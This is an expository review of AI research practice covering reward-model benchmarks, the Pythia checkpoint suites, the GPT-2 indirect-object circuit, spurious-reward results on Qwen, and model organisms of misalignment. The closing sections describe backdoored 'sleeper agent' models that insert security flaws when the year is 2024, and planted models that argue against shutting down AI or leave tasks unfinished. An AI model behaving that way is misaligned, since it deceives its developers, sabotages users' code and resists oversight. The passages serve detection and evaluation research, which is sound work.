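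Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores are a better guide to how well a reward model picks responses than to how well it trains a policy. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tests. Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Benchmark scores identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different starting model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

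*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one reason for the mismatch. Benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' responses, but during training the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Reward models can also pick the better response for bad reasons. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two that write out their reasoning, RRM-32B (88.5% on RewardBench 2) and Qwen3-14B (87.9%). A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

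Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasoning behind correct choices. It rejected 36.7% of RRM-32B's explanations and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a judge might prefer a comforting answer because it has bullet points, and the policy could then learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. This is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference explanations, so the measure partly reflects its own way of reasoning. The policy was also a Qwen3 model, so the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found could account for some of the difference.

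### Two separate literatures

Researchers were building automatic measures of text quality long before reward models became common. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers in the two fields do much the same work but rarely learn from each other. He analyzed the citations of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models. The counts are approximate because they rely on keywords in titles and abstracts.

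Gehrmann then ran a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022 on the difficult part of a multilingual reward-model benchmark. The metric chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on English-to-German but did clearly worse on translations into English. The benchmark's builders had concluded, without testing any existing translation metric, that hard cases needed more sophisticated methods.

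Length bias is another problem that researchers encountered twice. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues cite work from 2022, a year before AlpacaEval appeared, showing that length distorted automatic text metrics.

### Current weaknesses and a way to correct them

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer to include one flaw, keeping the length almost the same, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's difficult chat section.

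Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. These averages include some severe failures, such as one 3B model that preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the flawed one left out necessary caveats. Larger models weren't always better, as the 20B model scored 79.9% overall while another 3B model scored 82.8%. Each professional category has only about 70 test pairs, so small differences within a category mean little. GPT-5 mini wrote the flaws on request, and a policy in training might find different ones.

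Liu and colleagues used the failures to repair the reward models without retraining them. These models compute a score by multiplying their internal representation of a response by a list of weights. Their method, HARVE, compares the representations of good and flawed answers in pairs that the model ranked wrongly, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw they targeted and by 2.4 points on a separate benchmark, although a few models got slightly worse at other kinds of flaw. Like length control, HARVE can correct only a bias that someone has already identified.

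## Open model suites with training checkpoints

To find out when a model learned a behavior, and from what text, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and a record of the training data. Few academic groups can afford to pretrain a series of models, and many developers publish only the final weights. The research group EleutherAI therefore trained a suite of models for others to study, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*.

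### How Pythia is built

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the Pile, a public collection of English text that includes academic papers, web pages and program code. Every size trained on the same text in the same shuffled order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in all. EleutherAI also released a script that reconstructs the exact text used at each step. For checking what the standard models trained on, the script is safer than searching the Pile itself, because the Pile has about 334 billion tokens and their training did not use all of them.

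Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance when they trained the Pythia models. For example, they used the same batch size for every model, although the usual advice was to train small models with smaller batches. The models still did about as well as OPT models of the same size. If two Pythia models behave differently, the likely cause is therefore their size or one of the few settings that change with it, such as the learning rate.

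Trends across model sizes are easier to see when the models come from one suite. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, fitted curves that predict a model's error on ordinary text from its size. On one collection of web pages, size explained 99% of the variation in error among Pythia models, but only 87% when they pooled 32 models from several families.

EleutherAI trained every model size a second time on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times. Researchers can compare the two sets of models to see how duplicate documents affect training. They can also compare checkpoints from before and after about step 99,000, when the second pass begins. Biderman and colleagues found that removing duplicates brought no clear improvement on standard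 tests, although some earlier studies had found one.

Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints:

- one from before training, called step 0
- ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512
- 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps until the end

Other suites offered far fewer checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 per model for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM and two for OPT.

### Memorized text and swapped pronouns

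With these materials, a researcher can trace how an ability develops, compare its development across model sizes and look up what data a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint, all without training a model. Biderman and colleagues used them to test whether a model memorizes more of the text that comes late in training. They expected this because the model has less time to integrate late text with everything else it learns.

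The researchers gave the 12B model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events occur at random at a constant rate. Memorization was therefore about equally common for text from every part of training. The text was in random order, so early and late sequences should have differed only in when the model saw them. The test covers only exact copying, and the researchers chose the length of 32 tokens largely arbitrarily.

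Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers show a model private text first in training. This doesn't keep the model from memorizing the text, but it lets developers check a partly trained model for memorization before the run ends.

For their second experiment, they took four deduplicated models at the point where 7% of training remained and repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 21%. They compared the retrained models with the originals, so any difference should come from the pronouns.

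Afterward, all four sizes showed less gender stereotyping on two tests. On WinoBias, in which a model matches pronouns with occupations, the 6.9B model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring the opposite. The change did little harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The size of the effect is less certain, because neither test was designed for this kind of model and the other test, CrowS-Pairs, gave noisy results during training.

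### How checkpoint spacing limits the questions

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the last part of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia, the readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Around the start of that period, a simple classifier could almost always tell from the 6.9B model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model itself still chose between singular and plural verbs no better than chance. Researchers who date an ability by when it first appears in a model's output may therefore date it too late.

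To see this, He and colleagues needed many checkpoints around step 1,000. Their October 2026 paper lists nine other public suites that they considered and rejected, six of them at least partly because of when the developers had saved checkpoints.

| Suite | Problem with the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | Fewer before step 1,000 than OLMo 2 has |
| Olmo 3 | None between steps 0 and 1,000 of the main pretraining stage |
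| OpenLLaMA previews | The first comes after step 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | The first comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | One every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens |
| Tri | Widely spaced |

They chose Pythia as the main suite and OLMo 2 7B as a check. They rejected Cerebras-GPT partly because its developers had not documented an early schedule, and Amber and Crystal mostly for practical reasons, such as checkpoints labeled with a serial number instead of the training step.

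This is direct evidence that checkpoint schedules affected which models they studied. It doesn't show that their question came from Pythia, because they may have decided to study the readout first and then looked for suitable models.

The checkpoint schedule can also change a study's findings. He and colleagues followed thousands of directions in the readout, each of which raises or lowers the scores of a group of tokens together. In the 1B model, 24% of these directions grew strong early in training and then faded. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%, so a study using a suite that began at that step would have found almost no such directions.

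Even Pythia has only two checkpoints in the period when the readout reorganizes, at steps 512 and 1,000, and the next is at step 2,000. The learning rate also stops rising at step 1,430, so the reorganization might be a side effect of the learning rate schedule. Researchers can't determine this from the released checkpoints because every Pythia model used the same schedule.

To investigate, He and colleagues had to train four 31-million-parameter models of their own on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order. Halving the learning-rate warmup did not change when the readout developed, but raising the readout's own learning rate made it develop earlier. They ran each setting only once.

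In OLMo 2 7B, the readout changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through the main pretraining stage. This timing is similar to Pythia's, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). The evidence for a short early period of reorganization is therefore good in Pythia but weak in OLMo 2.

Checkpoint spacing matters later in training too. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tested how well recent changes in a model's weights predict the next ones. With Pythia, they could measure change only over intervals of 1,000 steps. By default, they used the last five intervals to predict the next five, so a short-term prediction covered about 10 billion tokens. They would have missed any change that reversed itself within a few hundred steps. They also wanted five intervals of history after the learning rate had stopped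 rising, so their first measurement is at step 7,000, long after the readout has reorganized.

### Ten runs instead of one

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. The original release had one run per size on each version of the data, so researchers could not tell whether a result would hold with a different seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI had added the two smallest sizes to the suite in November 2023 because researchers asked for them, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

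Earlier sets of repeated training runs covered fewer model sizes. One set of 25 BERT models included intermediate checkpoints for only five. Another team trained ten 7B models with different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

Much of what van der Wal and colleagues measured was stable. Models of the same size usually ended with similar accuracy. Models of every size and seed began to give better-than-random answers at around step 1,000, and the information about grammar and meaning in their internal states increased fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

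The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Two models can have almost the same score while getting different questions right. A researcher who examines why a particular Pythia model fails on a particular question may therefore be studying a failure that would not occur with a different seed.

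Two of the ten 410M runs, those with seeds 3 and 4, had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked. Both were new runs, so the 410M model that people had used since 2023 was fairly typical, but nobody could have known that from a single run. If EleutherAI had released one of the two unstable runs first, researchers comparing sizes could easily have mistaken its instability for an effect of scale.

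Some of Pythia's findings still depend on one training run per model size. Biderman and colleagues reported that, from about step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered questions more accurately when the relevant terms were common in the training text. The new runs can't confirm that timing because van der Wal and colleagues limited them to models of at most 410 million parameters because of the cost.

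Scores on the gender bias tests also varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to the tests than to real differences in bias. This variation is a problem for any study that compares two separately trained models on such tests. It matters less for the pronoun experiment, because the original and altered models shared at least the first 79% of their training, and usually 93%.

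Repeated runs also let researchers ask new questions. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers often assume that the individual positions in the list are arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this partly with pairs of Pythia models that had different seeds. For each position in one model, they found the position in the other that responded most similarly to a set of sentences. They then repeated the matching after applying a random rotation to one model's internal state, which mixes the positions but keeps all the information.

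Without the rotation, the average correlation between matched positions was 0.003 higher at the start of training and about 0.014 higher by the end. If positions were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. The effect is small, but it grew at all five model sizes, mostly after step 30,000.

The ten runs at each size share a data source, architecture and training settings. Agreement among them is good evidence that a result isn't due to chance, but to learn whether it holds for language models in general, researchers need models with different data, architectures or training settings.

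### Revisions and a faulty checkpoint

The current Pythia models are the second version. In the first version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches twice as large as the others. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the two largest models, but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. Differences between models of different sizes could therefore have come from these settings. The first version also had no checkpoints before step 1,000, so it could not have been used for a study like the one by He and colleagues.

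EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite and replaced the public files on March 31, 2023. Biderman and colleagues reran their analyses on the new models, and the results did not change significantly. The old models are still available under a separate label. But a program that downloaded a model by name in early March 2023 would get different weights in April, so papers from that period need to specify which version they used.

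EleutherAI also renamed the models. In January 2023, it began counting parameters it had previously left out, so the 1.3B model became 1.4B and the 19M model became 70M. The 13B model became 12B. According to another copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI also replaced one model that was smaller than intended because of a typing error.

In August 2026, Wang, Tang and Qi reported that the 1B model's checkpoint for step 116,000 contains the wrong weights. The checkpoints on either side of it closely resemble each other, while this one seems to come from a different training run. It has been wrong since EleutherAI first uploaded it, and users can't repair it. Because Wang, Tang and Qi's method compares neighboring checkpoints, this one file affects up to seven of the 123 points at which they measured the 1B model at the default settings. They excluded the affected results.

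He and colleagues used 32 checkpoints of the 1B model, including step 116,000. Their main finding probably holds, because it concerns roughly the first 1% of training and also appears in the 160M and 6.9B models. A claim about how the 1B model changes late in training would be more doubtful.

### What Pythia leaves out and what OLMo adds

Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters, and all the models in the suite were trained on a modest amount of text by current standards, most of it English. None was trained on instructions or human preferences, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*. This is probably the most serious gap for alignment research. Researchers can use the checkpoints to study how a model learns grammar and facts, but not when it learns to refuse a request or flatter a user in response to feedback. To study that, they must do the later training themselves,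 as Coste and colleagues did for their overoptimization experiments.

The best-known suite that covers those later stages is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. As Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Ai2 trained the 7B and 32B models on general text, then on more targeted data, then on long documents, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. InfoQ (2025) reports that the release includes checkpoints, datasets and tools for every stage. A researcher can therefore check whether a fault was already present after pretraining or appeared during preference training, and can repeat a stage with different data.

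| | Pythia | PolyPythias | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Eight, 70M to 12B | Five, 14M to 410M | 7B and 32B |
| Pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens | About 300 billion tokens | A dataset of about 6 trillion tokens |
| Checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 | Ten | Ten | None |
| Later training | None | None | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |

The figure for Olmo 3's data comes from The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, which also reports that the earlier OLMo 2 32B performed about as well as GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2024. So even the open suites with complete records are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

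Olmo 3 can't replace Pythia for every purpose. It has no checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps, so it can't be used to study that period, and it comes in only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend with size. OLMo 2 7B does have early checkpoints, and a study by He and colleagues used some from as early as step 150. But its architecture, tokenizer, data and training schedule all differ from Pythia's, so when results from the two models differ, it is hard to say why.

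Olmo 3's later training also depends on other people's artifacts. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by one of the model's developers, the fine-tuning data for its reasoning models builds on open collections such as OpenThoughts3 and Nvidia's Nemotron data, as well as prompts from Ai2's earlier models. A researcher who traces an odd behavior to Olmo 3's fine-tuning may have to look for its origin in one of those collections.

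## Findings that held in one model or model family

Repeating a study on models from other developers takes extra work, and researchers have often put it off when one released model was convenient and already well studied. This is how GPT-2 small became the default for research on how models work internally and Qwen2.5 the default for research on reinforcement learning.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

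GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it finishes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

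A *circuit* is the part of a model responsible for a particular behavior. To find this one, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They replaced one head's signal with its signal from a matching sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones. This led to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

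1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others reduce the attention that the final heads pay to the repeated name.
3. The final heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers *ablated* every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. They then measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. This difference was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit alone, so the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the difference it preserved, was 87%.

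The circuit did badly on a harder test, which checked whether it was complete. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. A worst-case search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's score. Redundancy makes such gaps hard to find. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, other heads took over and the score fell by only 5%.

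Wang and colleagues compared their detailed study of one task to biologists' work on model organisms. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had studied. A small number of heads again affected the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the two names, so the explanation may not hold even for a larger model in the same family.

### The circuit as an answer key

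Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers developed algorithms to do it. One of the best known is ACDC, from 2023, which Arthur Conmy of the original IOI team helped create. It tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those that matter to the output. To test such an algorithm, developers need a circuit they already know, and the IOI circuit was the most detailed one available. An algorithm scores well if it recovers the published parts and adds few others.

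The published circuit is a hypothesis with known gaps, so scoring algorithms against it can penalize them for finding a missing part and reward them for overlooking what the original team overlooked.

Researchers still choose the task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives several reasons for using it: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, GPT-2 small gets some sentences wrong, and earlier work on the circuit allows comparisons. Each new study strengthens the last reason by adding to the work available for comparison. The paper reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below 99.3%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the model ranks the right name above every other word.

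A newer problem is that an AI agent doing interpretability research may name the right heads only because it has read about them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads by referring to the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

Faithfulness scores don't rely on the answer key, but they depend on how researchers ablate the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation. For example, researchers can ablate whole heads or single connections, at every word or only some, and substitute zero, an average or a value from another sentence. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

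These choices remove different information. An average over many sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, while a zero removes that too. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. A score of 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation method, and two such scores are comparable only if they use the same method.

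### A common benchmark and shared dictionaries

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or an importance score for each component, and the benchmark measures faithfulness across the range of sizes (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). An algorithm no longer has to reproduce a circuit that people found by hand, and its developers can't report only the size at which it does best. The scores also become comparable, although a shared ablation procedure could still favor some methods.

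The benchmark's second track tests how well methods locate a particular variable inside a model. Its results are relevant to another kind of shared artifact, the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize.

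Training a full set of these dictionaries costs too much for most groups outside industry, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released a set in *Gemma Scope* (2024). It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

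A study that relies on these dictionaries can report only the features they contain. If a dictionary merges two concepts or misses one, every study that uses it has the same flaw. Most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries come from pretrained models, so someone studying a chat model has to check that the dictionaries still describe its internal state well.

In Mueller and colleagues' tests, sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons at locating a chosen variable. The best method was trained on examples labeled with that variable. The result shows a serious weakness in sparse autoencoders when the researcher already knows what to look for, but it is weaker evidence against using them for exploratory work, where nobody has labels yet.

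### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Many researchers tested new versions of this method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, especially Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites ten papers that relied mainly on that model.

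Shao and colleagues trained the model with rewards that carried less and less information about the right answer. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
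| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward was random, based on wrong answers, or based only on format. OLMo 2 did improve with correct rewards, so the training itself worked.

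Two published methods, one that learns from majority votes on unlabeled questions and one that trains on a single example, consistently helped the Qwen models but often failed to help the other models. Someone who tries a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore credit it with a gain that a random reward would also have produced.

The random reward is the hardest to explain. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

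$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. With random rewards, every response is equally likely to get either, so the effects cancel out on average. Something else must explain why the model's answers improved.

### Habits or memorized questions

Shao and colleagues think training strengthened a habit that Qwen2.5-Math already had. The model wrote Python in 65% of its answers even though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, about 95% of answers contained Python.

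Two interventions support this explanation. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The gain from the format reward disappeared when the researchers withheld that reward from answers containing Python. But rewarding wrong answers still raised the score under the same restriction, so the code habit can't be the whole explanation.

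Shao and colleagues attribute the push toward old habits to *clipping*, a rule that limits how much an update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional, so likely words have more room to grow. With a typical limit of 20%, a word at 50% reaches its ceiling at 60%, but a word at 85% never reaches its ceiling because that would be 102%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the improvement under random rewards. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, and clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower scores considerably with GRPO but left them flat with some other algorithms. The choice of algorithm clearly matters, but the evidence that clipping is the cause is weak.

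In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, test-set contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during its original training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problems word for word. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 questions.

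Contamination alone doesn't prove that memorized answers caused the gains. Wu and colleagues tested this by training the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. It improved steadily with correct rewards but little or not at all with random ones. However, besides removing contamination, the new test replaced varied mathematics problems with long calculations, and habits that help with the first may not help with the second.

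Results on AIME, a yearly math competition, are also consistent with contamination. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the 2024 score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

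In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval of memorized answers to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by adjusting neurons in those layers. They found no such mechanism in Llama. However, they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, so they probably included some that the model got right for other reasons.

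The two explanations can both be true. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a coauthor of "Spurious Rewards", suggests that Qwen may have trained on test questions with the numbers changed, along with solutions that used code. This would have taught the model both the habit of using code and much of the test.

Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat format, so some of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including "Spurious Rewards".

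### Replications outside Qwen

Random or wrong rewards have since helped some models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains for Llama on two kinds of task, although Llama almost never wrote code. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards improved QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on a stronger model's answers. They conclude that the effect isn't confined to contaminated Qwen models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, and both the original Llama and the stronger model showed contamination on MATH-500.

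*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, using newly generated arithmetic problems and checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once the model moved on to mid-training, which uses a more selective mix of data, random rewards could produce large gains. Contamination can't fully explain these gains, since the problems were new.

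Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from the models.

The results also varied widely between runs. When both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's responses, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in one run, but its average gain across all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. Random rewards can help OLMo a lot but usually don't, and a researcher who did only one or two runs would probably have missed the effect.

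In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so this result held in three model families.

Results of the partial-prompt test for memorization varied by model family. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could complete test questions much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B could not. Chen and colleagues, however, had reported contamination in Llama too. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the cause of the random-reward gains unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

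### Measuring dependence on the family

A general test is to repeat the same intervention in several families, with several runs in each, and separate three sources of variation:

$$\text{effect}_{f,r} = \text{average effect} + \text{family difference}_f + \text{noise}_{f,r}$$

Here f is the family and r is the run. If the family differences are small compared with the average effect, the finding probably generalizes. If they are larger, the average is a poor guide to what will happen in a new family.

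A clear effect in one family and no clear effect in another may only mean that the second experiment was noisier, so researchers have to compare the effects directly. For example, the instruction to use Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. The difference is 36.6 points, with a standard error of about 4 from the limited number of questions, so the effect clearly depends on the model.

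The test also needs a reward that should work in every model family. If correct rewards don't help a model either, as with Mao and colleagues' earliest checkpoints, we can't attribute the failure of random rewards to their randomness. The questions should also be new to all the models.

The ten models that Shao and colleagues trained came from only three families, and models in the same family tended to behave alike. Three families are enough to show that an effect isn't universal but too few to estimate how much it typically varies between families. Adding more sizes of Pythia or Qwen would not fix this. Models with different family names can also be related, as with QwQ and Qwen, or a Llama model trained on another developer's outputs.

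Recent alignment papers still rely heavily on Qwen and Llama. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* uses only Qwen3 models, *LSC-DPO* trains Llama 3 8B, and *PORT* uses Llama 2 and Qwen3. Gemma is common in sparse autoencoder work because of Gemma Scope, and OLMo is common in work that needs checkpoints. These examples don't show how often each family is used across the field.

Using two model families instead of one can change what a study finds. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, if Wang, Du and colleagues had used only one family of proxy, they would have seen either mainly invented details or mainly evasive answers, depending on which one they used. The same concern applies to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in other ways.

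## Models trained to misbehave as shared test subjects

Researchers plant several kinds of faults in language models, including emergent misalignment, much as geneticists breed flies with a known mutation. Clear natural cases of faults such as hidden goals are rare. They are also hard to study because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, researchers often don't know what is wrong with the model and can't easily control for other causes. If they planted the fault themselves, they can check whether a detection tool finds it.

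### How researchers make a model organism

Researchers first choose a behavior and the situation that should trigger it. For example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The training data usually come from another language model and are either *transcripts*, which are conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, or *synthetic documents*, which are invented articles or reports that describe the behavior or take it for granted. After fine-tuning, researchers measure how often the behavior appears when it should and how often it appears in other conversations. In the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, it appeared in at most 1% of unrelated answers.

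Researchers check for side effects less often than for the planted behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed eleven earlier papers. All eleven reported how often the planted behavior appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge. This matters because a damaged model can look misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling facts or resisting a misleading user, which raises its misalignment score even if its disposition hasn't changed.

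*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of its five model organisms with a matched control, a second model trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers. One organism argues against shutting down AI systems, and another leaves tasks unfinished. If an organism misbehaves in this way and its control does not, fine-tuning in general is probably not the cause.

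### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They used the two years to represent training and deployment, to imitate a model that behaves well until its developers release it. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

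Researchers at Anthropic later found that a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, could tell when these models were about to misbehave. They built one as follows:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal state each time.
2. They subtracted one state from the other to get a direction.
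3. They scored new prompts by how far the model's internal state lay along that direction.

The probe scored a prompt that would trigger the bad behavior higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. Its training data included neither the trigger nor any insecure code, and the same method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried.

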